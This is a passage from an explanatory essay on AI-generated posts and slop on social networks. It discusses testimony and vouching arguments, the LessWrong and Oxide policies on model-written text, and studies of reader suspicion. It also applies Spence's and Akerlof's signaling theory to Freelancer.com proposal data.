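Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence shows only associations. A trend toward fantasy could explain the exception, and more competition from other human authors could have reduced some authors' earnings. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) also give a less gloomy picture of the book market in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. Unlike the illustrators on Pixiv, established authors kept up their output of books written without AI, and AI books left readers slightly better off. New e-books on Amazon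 rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Authors may be writing as much as before but earning less for each book.

### What turns supply into exposure

The most important feature is probably who chooses what people see. A feed that recommends strangers' posts gives every upload a chance of being seen, unlike a feed limited to followed accounts. Deezer removed that chance for AI tracks by not recommending them, but this works only for tracks it can detect.

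Another factor is how easily one item can replace another. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose genre fiction partly because its readers come back for familiar plots, which a model can imitate. A short video of a strange animal is just as replaceable, but a stranger's wedding photographs are no substitute for a sister's. AI content should therefore displace more human work in feeds that people open for entertainment than in feeds they open to keep up with friends.

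How people pay for content also matters. The sales lead of books without AI text over books with a lot of it was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a book made with little effort can find readers more easily. Social networks lower that barrier further because every post is free to view, and some platforms also pay people whose posts get views. If a platform also lets accounts post as often as they like, with no penalty for posts that fail, spammers can keep trying until one earns money.

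Simon and Altay say that flooding the news with AI content would be a concern where people are very unsure whom to trust and have little control over what they see. They also accept that AI content could have more influence where few other messages are circulating. For example, a false report about the water supply in a town with no newspaper may be the only report on it that people see that day, while a false report about a national election has to compete with national coverage.

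## What does a reader lose when a person may not have written the post?

A flood of bad posts would crowd out good ones even if people had written them all. The argument about authorship is different because it applies to even a single good post. People who make this argument think readers lose something when they can no longer assume that somebody meant the words they are reading.

### The testimony argument

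The fullest version is in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* by TsviBT (2025), who posts under that name on the discussion forum LessWrong. TsviBT argues that readers do more with a text than take in its words. They decide how far to believe it, ask its author questions and remember the author next time, and all of this depends on how the text was produced. TsviBT is replying to an idea very close to step 3 of the same-harm argument, that the thinking behind two identical texts seems to make no difference because readers see only the text.

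This matters most for testimony, a statement that a person offers as their own belief or experience and that others can hold them to. People can't easily check most of what others tell them, such as an expert's opinion or a story about someone's childhood, so they rely on what they know about the speaker. They might trust one friend about mathematics and another about photography, and trust either less after a few bad tips. This only works if speakers risk some of their reputation on what they say. TsviBT objects to people who post a model's text and, when it turns out to be wrong, excuse themselves by saying it was only AI output.

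Listeners also need to find out where a claim came from. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both relied on Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can discover that by questioning Carol and Bob. If they had each posted a paragraph written by a model, they might not know where the accusation started.

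A model can answer follow-up questions too, and it can often give sources. TsviBT's argument is compatible with this, because even if language models had minds and could give testimony, it wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it.

By this argument, the two onion posts differ little. The man who typed his lied about his grandmother, and the person who pasted in the model's version also published a lie. If a commenter catches either of them, readers can distrust that account in future. The difference is clearer for sincere posts. If a nurse's advice about fevers is hard to follow, a worried parent can ask what she has seen on her own ward, but someone who only pasted in the same advice has no such experience to describe.

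*LLM-generated text is not testimony* also gives a practical argument against posting a model's text. If the text includes something surprising, people who haven't checked it shouldn't post it, and people who have checked it thoroughly know enough to write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that anyone who understands a subject can write about it well. TsviBT concedes that the more a person changes a model's draft, the less the objection applies.

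### How LessWrong turned the argument into a rule

LessWrong's moderators drew on TsviBT's post in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which announced a new policy in March 2026. The old guideline allowed AI help if writers spent at least a minute on every 50 words, left out anything they hadn't verified, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the style condition amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

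Under the new policy, writers must put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. LLM output includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't include light edits, code, or facts and arguments that a writer found with a model's help and put into their own words. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, now including posts by established users.

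The announcement departs from TsviBT's reasoning at one point. The case for its policy rests only on someone other than the poster having produced the text, so a reader can accept it without believing that a model's text has no mind behind it. The comparison is with plagiarism, which steals credit from the real author but also misleads readers about what the plagiarist believes. If a reader asks why a writer is so confident about a claim, the writer may have to admit that the model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident about it.

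Another LessWrong moderator was less concerned about false "I" statements than about the poster's "implicit vouching" that each statement is interesting and worth adding to the discussion, whether or not the poster agrees with it. The two concerns can lead to different judgments of the same post. A model's summary of a tax law is hardly false testimony, because it makes no claims about anyone's experience or convictions. But someone who posts it without reading it has vouched for it without knowing whether it deserves other people's time.

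The loss of vouching explains what is wrong with a lot of slop better than the loss of testimony does. Viewers don't take the video of a spider turning into a giraffe as a sincere statement of belief, but they might reasonably expect that somebody thought it worth watching. This also fits Willison's definition of slop as unreviewed content. People have long vouched carelessly by sharing articles they hadn't read, but in the past an article's writer had usually read it.

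The policy's hardest case came from Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally. He dictates a rough draft, asks a model to tidy it in his style, then edits the result. He suggested that writers in his position could declare that they stand by the content as much as if they had written it themselves. One reply accepted this as roughly the right standard, but moderators didn't trust people to apply it correctly. New users often made the same declaration about slop, and experienced users got it wrong too, though less often. The moderators were happy with Nanda's posts and said that light editing of dictated text didn't need a block. Their concern was that readers see the same declaration from careful and careless writers.

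### The effort argument

The computer company Oxide makes a separate argument in RFD 576, its guidelines on how employees should use language models. Writing normally takes more work than reading, so readers who struggle with a passage can assume that the writer understood it, which gives them a reason to keep trying. If a model wrote the passage, the person who published it may not have understood it or even read it, and readers might spend their time looking for a meaning it doesn't have.

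Effort matters here as evidence of understanding. *The social contract of writing*, Johanna Larsson's essay on Oxide's guidelines, treats it more as a matter of fairness. She finds it infuriating to spend time on a text when the author didn't, even if the content is correct and properly researched. Knowing that the content was sound would satisfy a reader who only wanted evidence of understanding.

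Her complaint probably explains why people react so strongly, but it is harder to defend as an account of what readers lose. Someone who wanted a correct answer and got one is no worse informed because it took the author ten seconds. Readers also don't usually feel cheated when they learn that a talented columnist writes quickly. They seem to mind when nobody was paying attention, which is closer to the moderator's point about vouching.

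Neither version of the effort argument applies well to very short posts. The onion post takes a few seconds to read, and nobody assumes its author worked hard on it. The argument is stronger for a long answer on Reddit or a 300-word post on LinkedIn, and Pangram's data suggest that AI text is also more common among longer posts.

Oxide also limits the argument by kind of writing. It rules out model-written text in public writing, including social media posts, and in personal messages such as emails. But it allows some in what it calls operational writing, such as technical documentation, where readers expect the text to be correct and hardly care who wrote it. An employee still has to check the text and take responsibility for it.

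Bryan Cantrill, who wrote the guidelines, argues in *The revolt of the reader* (2026) that readers can easily recognise a model's writing and that they punish it. He cites Cynthia Dunlop's survey of 668 developers, in which 78% said they stop reading immediately when they detect a model's writing and 71% said they avoid the author in future. In the same survey, 98% preferred an author's own imperfect writing to a version polished by a model.

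These are strong reactions, but respondents chose to take the survey, and their actual behavior may differ from what they reported. On LinkedIn, posts with more signs of AI got slightly more engagement than the same authors' other posts. Developers who read technical blogs may be less forgiving than LinkedIn users, or LinkedIn users may not notice the signs.

### Which posts do the objections cover?

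One objection is that a good argument is good whoever made it. A reader can check a proof line by line, run a piece of code, or follow a link to the official statistics, and after that the author's sincerity and effort add nothing. The objection therefore applies to posts that include their own evidence, as long as readers have the time and skill to check it.

It doesn't cover posts that rely on the author's own experience as evidence, such as the review of the kettle with the broken handle or an eyewitness account of a protest. Many posts fall between these and arguments that can be judged without knowing who wrote them. A reader can check every fact in a case for a new housing policy but may not know which facts the writer left out, and someone who knows the subject and will answer questions can help with that. The policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested are also in this middle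 group, although readers seem to have treated them as arguments they could judge without knowing the author.

Another objection is that people have always published words that someone else wrote. Politicians employ speechwriters, companies have press offices, and form letters come from templates. The Stanford Humanities Center essay *When Clarity Starts to Sound Like AI, Democracy Is in Trouble* points out that corporate copy and "inspirational" social media posts had a smooth, impersonal tone long before AI. This objection holds for official accounts, because readers of a ministry's post don't imagine that the minister typed it, and they know whom to blame if it is wrong.

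The comparison with ghostwriting works less well for ordinary people's posts. Hardly anyone could afford a ghostwriter for a message of condolence or a complaint about a landlord, so readers could assume, without thinking about it, that the words were the sender's own. That assumption is weaker now that almost anyone can have such a post written for free.

### How well can people vouch for a model's words?

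Perhaps the most serious objection is that a person can vouch for text they did not write. The manager who posted a model's draft after agreeing with it was offering testimony, because they could explain and defend it if colleagues asked. The objection applies to posts by people who know the subject, have read the draft closely and will answer for it.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested what happens when people approve a model's version of their views. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with three political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. For each proposition, a model then wrote a paragraph from one of those three answers, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor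 ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

Next, 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. The model paragraphs gave them a noticeably different impression of the writers than the writers' own paragraphs did, even though the comparison left out model paragraphs that the writers had liked less. The first five rows use a scale from 0 to 100.

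| How writers came across | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Native speaker of English | odds 4.1 times as high |

Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about such effects, the warning made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the model's text. So a writer can sincerely vouch for a paragraph that gives readers an impression the writer would object to.

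However, the study compares each model paragraph with the writer's own, which isn't necessarily more accurate. A shy person may write timidly about a view they hold firmly, and the model's more confident version could be closer to the truth. The results are a good reason to doubt that a writer's approval guarantees an accurate impression, but they don't show that people approve text they don't mean.

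### Who gets to take part?

People also defend AI help because it lets people take part who have little time or practice, or who are writing in a second language. *Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts*, a survey report on technical blogging, gives this view some support. Among developers who always wrote with a language model, 40% had never written a blog post before, and another 20% had done so twice a year or less. Some of them might otherwise have kept useful knowledge to themselves.

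TsviBT would still rather read a clumsy sentence from someone struggling to express a real insight, because a reader can often work out what the person meant. But writers can't count on strangers to be that generous. In Dunlop's survey, only 23% of respondents said they would react differently if they knew that a non-native speaker had used AI for help with the language. Oxide can set a strict rule because it hires people partly for their writing, which its guidelines call a "luxury", but a public network can't choose its users that way.

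This objection applies to people who have something of their own to report, like the patient who asks a model to help with the grammar when she describes her chemotherapy. It doesn't apply to an account that posts generated advice on twenty illnesses that nobody behind it has had or studied. Readers may not be able to tell the two apart by their prose, so the patient has reason to worry about what readers will assume.

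### What happens when readers suspect AI

The best-known evidence on suspicion predates ChatGPT. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed Americans short profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by people, and asked them to rate each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, some of the 389 participants believed that the hosts had written every profile, and others believed that an AI system had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64.

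Trust fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. In their third experiment, 208 participants rated profiles that earlier readers had judged to sound either human or like AI. The averages below come from that experiment's regression results.

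| What participants believed or did | Profiles that sounded human | Profiles that sounded like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Believed hosts had written all of them | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Believed they were mixed, saw no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Believed they were mixed, saw labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Believed they were mixed, guessed the author first | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Profiles that sounded like AI scored lower than human-sounding ones, by about 3 points without labels, 4 with labels and 5 when participants had to guess the author first. The difference without labels was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. These figures are a better guide to the effect of suspicion than the much larger gap people often quote, between the average of 78.3 for profiles that participants thought were definitely human and 61.7 for those they thought were definitely AI-generated. Some participants may have suspected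 AI because they already disliked the host.

Uncertainty about who wrote something doesn't explain the Replicant Effect, because trust fell even when labels showed whether AI had written the text. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that a mixture of human and AI writing makes people notice authorship and use it to judge the host. Some participants thought that using AI was lazy, and one wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

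Hosts whose profiles sounded human didn't lose trust significantly, so the mixture did not make people distrust everyone. The hosts who lost trust were those who happened to sound like a machine, although they had written their profiles themselves. Social networks now contain this kind of mixture, but a profile is an unusual sort of post because its whole purpose is to help a stranger decide whether to trust someone.

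Readers may not think about authorship unless something prompts them. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) did not mention AI when they asked 214 people to rate four posts each. One was a real LinkedIn post from before 2020, and the other three were real posts that a model had revised. The revised posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, which is a negligible difference. When the researchers then asked who had written each post, participants were right 49% of the time and tended to assume that it was a person.

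This supports the same-harm argument, because readers don't react to a difference they don't notice. But it also illustrates TsviBT's worry. Some of the revised posts contained an extra idea that the model had invented on request, and readers rated these as more trustworthy than posts the model had only been asked to refine. They therefore gave the supposed authors credit for ideas that weren't theirs.

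Cantrill is confident that readers can tell, and he may still be right in his own case. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing recognised AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. In other experiments, most readers did little better than chance.

### AI tools in a live discussion

In a real conversation, people also react to one another. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site that looked like an ordinary forum. Each group spent ten minutes discussing each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI tool, while others had one of four: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or prompts for starting a conversation.

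All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, for example, the average rose from about 19 words to 29. The conversation prompts also spread participation more evenly within groups, which supports the view that AI can help hesitant people join in.

None of the tools improved readers' overall view of the discussion. People given the chat assistant or conversation prompts found others' comments less informative and lower in quality than the control groups did. Every tool led to more "dislike" reactions. Participants also gave lower ratings to the replies they received, except in the groups with suggested replies.

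Participants in the control groups believed that 13.8% of the others were using AI, compared with 37.7% to 43.6% in the groups with AI tools. Whether these estimates were too high depends on what counts as using AI. In the chat groups, 94% of participants consulted the assistant at least once, but only 13–16% of their comments overlapped with its wording.

Møller and colleagues conclude that AI can lower the quality of the conversation that follows, even among people who don't use it. But their experiment can't show how much of the decline came from suspicion. People in the groups with AI tools read longer and often more generic comments, and they also knew that AI was available, so either could have made the discussion less pleasant.

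### People suspect what they dislike

If people can't reliably recognise AI, they have to judge by something else, and they may go by whether they like the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated. The test also asked for their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite, 76.6% believed that a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of the other participants who judged the same pictures. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

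The pattern held for all 50 pictures, and it was similar for AI-generated and human-made favourites. Even among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite. In every opinion group, at least a third of people chose an AI-generated picture that they believed a human had made.

People may take their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a human made it, or they may enjoy it more because they believe a human made it. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine which. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging who had written them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human. The order suggests that liking came first, but people could already have suspected who or what wrote a poem while reading it.

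Calling a post AI-generated can partly be another way of calling it bad. Dibia found the same ambiguity in 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer suspected AI authorship, and these reviewers complained more than others about shallow content and poor presentation. Some gave concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic writing.

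The subject of a book may matter too. Suspicion of AI use appeared in 35.1% of critical reviews of books about generative AI (only 13 of 37), compared with at most 5.7% for any other category. Those books may have contained AI text more often, or their readers may already have had AI in mind. Dibia measured what reviewers alleged, not who wrote the books, so these figures can't show how many authors were wrongly accused.

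### The cost of a false accusation

Readers who judge by taste whether a post is AI-generated will sometimes suspect people who wrote every word. In the experiment by Joos and colleagues, participants attributed human-written posts to AI in 48 of 214 judgements, or 22%. The researchers had asked them to judge, so people scrolling through a feed would presumably make fewer accusations. But a popular post has thousands of readers, and a single accusation can start an argument in the comments.

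Readers also use misleading clues. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) describes how people try to spot AI text by its wordiness or grammatical mistakes, neither of which is reliable. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that people reading self-descriptions treat first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Mentioning an invented grandmother would therefore make the onion post seem more human, while a careful summary of the medical evidence might seem less so.

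In the Stanford Humanities Center essay, the writer describes how GPTZero's detector classed a piece of the writer's own work as AI-generated, giving reasons such as its simple structure and logical transitions. The tool then offered to "humanize" the text. The altered version, which the writer found chattier and less exact, passed as entirely human.

The essay's larger concern is how readers will treat writers they don't know. Clear, plain writing used to let people consider an argument without knowing or liking the person who made it. If plain writing now looks suspicious, readers may rely instead on writers they already recognise. A well-known blogger can say "I wrote this myself" and expect her followers to believe her, but a newcomer can't. The testimony argument can have the same effect, since someone without a reputation has little to risk.

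Artists and students face similar accusations. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites an analysis of 140 art forums on Reddit, where users sometimes suspected AI without enough evidence. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 Reddit posts about students who said they had been falsely accused of cheating with AI. Those posts drew 4,893 comments, while 33 posts by students who admitted cheating and getting caught drew 126. These numbers show that many people recognise the fear of being falsely accused, but not how common false accusations are, because innocent students have more reason to complain in public and some of the students may have been lying.

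An accusation can also keep readers away from an author's later posts. Most of Dunlop's respondents said they avoid an author after they detect AI. If they really do, they will also avoid authors they have misjudged, who may never find out why those readers left. A student can appeal to a teacher and show earlier drafts, but a writer online usually has nobody to appeal to.

Oxide's newest rule shifts the burden of showing that a person wrote a post onto the writer. The company's public writing must be human-written and must also pass Pangram's detector before publication. Oxide trusts the detector and expects false alarms to be rare, but it accepts that employees may occasionally have to rework sentences they wrote themselves so that the software classifies them as human-written.

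## What does a platform lose when a well-made post no longer shows effort?

Oxide's employees have to get their prose past a detector because good prose no longer shows that a person worked on it. Some readers resent this on principle, but it also creates a practical problem for platforms. When writing well took time, some people with little to say presumably didn't bother, so moderators and ranking systems never had to deal with their posts. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how such effort conveys information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001) announced a prize for three of them, George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz.

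### Why a signal has to cost something

Employers can't see how good applicants are before hiring them, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when something applicants do can still be informative. Such a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones can send it with less money, time or unpleasantness. Otherwise, everyone facing the same reward makes the same choice.

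His main example involves education that doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose half of all workers are worth 1 to an employer and the other half are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it. A stronger worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so the education is worth getting. Only the stronger workers get educated, so the employer finds that educated workers are worth more and keeps paying them more.

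If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups of workers would be better off. So losing a signal doesn't always leave people worse off.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. People selling used cars know whether theirs is a "lemon", slang for a bad car, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars still for sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

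In Akerlof's numerical version, cars are worth anything from 0 to 2 to their owners, and 1.5 times as much to buyers. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no one trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

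### A feed where everyone can afford polish

Suppose one writer in five is able. Suppose also that readers get 4 units of value from an able writer's post and none from an unable writer's, and that they give each post as much attention as they expect it to be worth. A polished post, meaning one that is clear and well put together, takes an able writer 2 units of effort and an unable writer 6. An able writer therefore gains 4 − 2 = 2 by publishing one, while an unable writer would lose 2, since 4 − 6 = −2. As a result, only able writers publish polished posts, and readers can rely on polish to find them.

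AI then reduces the effort needed for a polished post to 0.5 for everyone, so less able writers start publishing them too. Now only one polished post in five comes from an able writer, the same share readers would get by picking writers at random. Once readers realise this, the attention a polished post earns falls to 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

| Who writes, and how | Cost | Gain before AI (reward 4) | Gain after AI (reward 0.8) |
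|---|---|---|---|
| Able writer, by hand | 2 | +2 | −1.2 |
| Unable writer, by hand | 6 | −2 | −5.2 |
| Anyone, with AI | 0.5 | – | +0.3 |

Posting with AI is still worth the effort, but writing by hand isn't, so able writers who refuse to use AI stop posting. They are in the same position as the owners of good cars. If half of the able writers refuse, 10 able and 80 unable writers remain out of every 100. The reward falls again, to 4 × 10/90, or about 0.44, which is less than the effort of posting with AI.

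In the car market, trade ends at that point. A real feed would probably fill with posts that took almost no effort, rather than empty, because an AI post can take far less effort than 0.5 and spammers need only an occasional popular post.

The signal fails because AI removes the difference in effort between able and unable writers. Making writing easier for everyone wouldn't be enough. If AI had only halved the effort, from 2 to 1 for able writers and from 6 to 3 for unable ones, readers could have started to expect twice as much polish. Assuming that twice the polish takes twice the effort, the two groups would be back at 2 and 6, and only able writers would meet the new standard.

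For careful writers to leave, readers must also notice that polish no longer shows effort. Until they do, a polished post still earns 4, which leaves a gain of 3.5 if it was made with AI and 2 if an able writer made it by hand. The network is flooded with weak posts, but its good writers have no reason to leave.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of a failing signal come from Freelancer.com, a site where employers advertise short digital jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs advertised between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, based mostly on how well it was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant had evidently read the advertisement and understood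 the task. The site's records also showed that, before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening an advertisement and applying.

Even that small effort was informative. Applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding about $26 less.

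After March 2024, a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15. This figure understates the decline, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered a bigger difference in tailoring. Each additional point on the scale had lost about two-thirds of its effect on employers.

Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star ratings, although that result covers only 1,659 people who got the job.

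Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without written proposals to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay for the same job, so they couldn't easily compensate by charging less.

However, the market's total value to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Workers lost 4%, even after counting the time they saved on proposals. Employers gained slightly because they paid about 5% less, which more than made up for hiring weaker workers.

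The simulation removes the signal completely, which hadn't happened on the real site. It also bases its measure of workers' ability on their prices and the effort they put into applications. Its "most able" workers are therefore partly the people who found careful proposals worth writing, so the 19% is a rough estimate.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) looked more closely at the launch of the site's AI tool, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a proposal matched those in the advertisement. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it helped most when workers had previously sent generic proposals, so it narrowed the differences that employers had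 relied on.

After the site launched its writing tool, the link between tailoring a proposal and getting a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. People who did their own tailoring seem to have lost some of the credit for it because employers could no longer tell who had. But some people who didn't use the site's tool may have used ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the launch, so the 36% doesn't measure the loss to people who wrote everything themselves.

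Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, grew 22% stronger, but the link between the score and job offers hardly changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed, or how much the work paid.

Those results are less gloomy than the simulation, but they cover only the first five months after the launch. Steady completion rates also don't rule out a decline in quality, because a job can be completed badly.

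Effort may still have helped workers get jobs. Most people who used the tool sent its draft within a minute, but Cui and colleagues found that a given worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing the draft. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, when the average chance was 0.44%. Workers may have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best, so the editing itself may not have raised their chances.

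Both studies use data from the same site, but experiments by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright on hiring and start-up investment offer some support (described in Fourie, 2026, *Writing Is Not Thinking*). When applicants had access to ChatGPT, evaluators became 4–9% less accurate at picking out the stronger ones.

### How far does this apply to a social network?

When a well-made post no longer shows effort, a platform loses little information about whether the post is true, because polish was always a weak sign of truth on social networks. Content farms paid for competent prose, press offices still do, and a nurse's accurate advice about fevers may be clumsily written.

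There is also reason to doubt that general polish was the useful signal on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured applicants who had tailored their proposals, but Galdin and Silbert found no measurable preference for the general qualities they scored, including clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant experience. An applicant could send one flawless proposal to a hundred employers, so those qualities didn't show effort on any particular job.

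The closest equivalent on a social network is a reply that addresses what somebody asked. When a parent on Reddit described a child's symptoms, an answer that addressed each one used to show that somebody had read the question. This signal may be largely intact on Reddit, where Pangram found very few AI-generated replies, but it is presumably weaker on LinkedIn.

Readers also have less chance than employers to learn that a signal no longer works. In Spence's theory, employers find out how good their workers are after hiring them and adjust what they pay the next applicants. On Freelancer.com, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before, but by only 29% among those who hadn't. Someone who likes a post about onions and infections hasn't paid anything and may never find out that it was wrong. Fourie points out that nobody has tested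 how quickly readers start to give fluent writing less weight once it becomes easy to produce.

In the LinkedIn data, longer posts were still getting more engagement in early 2026, which is consistent with readers adjusting slowly. But readers may simply like longer posts, and engagement doesn't show what they inferred about an author.

If readers are slow to adjust, the immediate danger is a flood of weak posts, not good writers leaving. Ranking software could prolong the flood because it learns from those readers' likes and comments.

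Lower prices also compensated employers in the simulation, but readers get no equivalent. A bad post takes as long to read as a good one of the same length, and readers can only scroll past it sooner. The small overall loss on Freelancer.com is therefore no reason to expect a small loss on a social network.

The theory fits some posts much better than others. Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. When AI makes writing easier, it destroys a signal that sorted people competing to look good, but it can make the message clearer for people who only want to pass something on. A volunteer who uses AI to tidy a notice about changed bus times isn't competing with anyone, and her neighbours lose nothing. A consultant trying to look like an expert to potential clients is much closer to a freelancer bidding for work.

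There is little direct evidence from social networks that careful writers leave because readers can't tell their work from AI output. The decline among illustrators on Pixiv is a poor example because labels there usually let viewers tell human work from AI output, so ordinary competition explains the decline better than Akerlof's theory does.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Market Design for AI* that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, lost much of its traffic after ChatGPT appeared. They attribute this to people getting their answers from AI, which would have happened even if every answer on the site had clearly been written by a person.

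Self-published fiction on Amazon is a closer match, although Amazon isn't a social network. Buyers weren't told which books contained AI text, and in most genres earnings fell even for books without any. That fits Akerlof's theory, but competition from a larger number of books could also explain it, and established authors hadn't left the market.

A proper test would need posts from before and after ChatGPT's release, and experts to judge their accuracy and substance. Researchers could then check whether polish became a worse guide to quality, and whether the best writers who avoided AI began to post less.

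### Reputation can take over, but newcomers don't have one

People who doubt this matters much can reply that readers will find other signals. Akerlof listed several ways markets cope with uncertain quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can stop buying. A familiar account on a social network is similar, since followers who feel misled can leave.

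Someone who posts on a social network every week can build a reputation for honesty, whereas the applicants in the job market that Spence described look for work too rarely for that to be worthwhile. Readers can also check a known identity, for example by looking up a doctor on a medical register, and technical proof of authorship might eventually help.

Live interaction is another possibility. Stiglitz shared the prize for work that, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, showed how people who know less can get information out of those who know more. For example, insurers offer cheaper policies to customers who agree to pay more of any claim themselves, which appeals mainly to people who expect few claims. A parent who asks a follow-up question during a nurse's live video does something similar, because someone who has worked on a ward can answer much more easily than someone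 who has only read out a script. This will work less well if convincing live fakes become easy to make.

Any signal that replaces visible effort also has to meet Spence's condition. The Twitter account behind the fake Pentagon explosion had a blue check, so the badge was too easy for a hoaxer to get.

Reputation may also be a poor substitute for what readers used to learn from the writing itself. Galdin and Silbert found that on Freelancer.com, applicants' visible characteristics, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in their estimated ability. So employers who relied more on work histories could avoid some risk without getting much better at finding able people. A large following on a social network may similarly reflect an early start or one lucky post.

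Newcomers will probably lose the most from the change. Among workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample, the share who had never been hired on the site rose from 71% before ChatGPT to 84% afterwards, and their share of applications rose from 13% to 21%. Meanwhile, employers were giving more weight to workers' records. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may favour established workers, but they didn't measure how newcomers fared. They also warn that losing the written signal could do more damage among college applicants and first-time job seekers, who have no reviews to use instead.

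A nurse with a new account might once have won her first readers with an unusually careful explanation of children's fevers. If readers now assume anyone could have generated it with AI, they may skip her post and go to an account they already follow.

Established accounts gain from this whether or not they deserve to. Akerlof similarly warned that the institutions markets use to restore trust can concentrate power. In Indian villages, moneylenders who knew their neighbours well could charge interest of 15%, 25% or even 50%, while big city banks had prime rates of 6–10%. An outside lender who tried to undercut them couldn't tell which borrowers would repay, and was likely to attract those who wouldn't.

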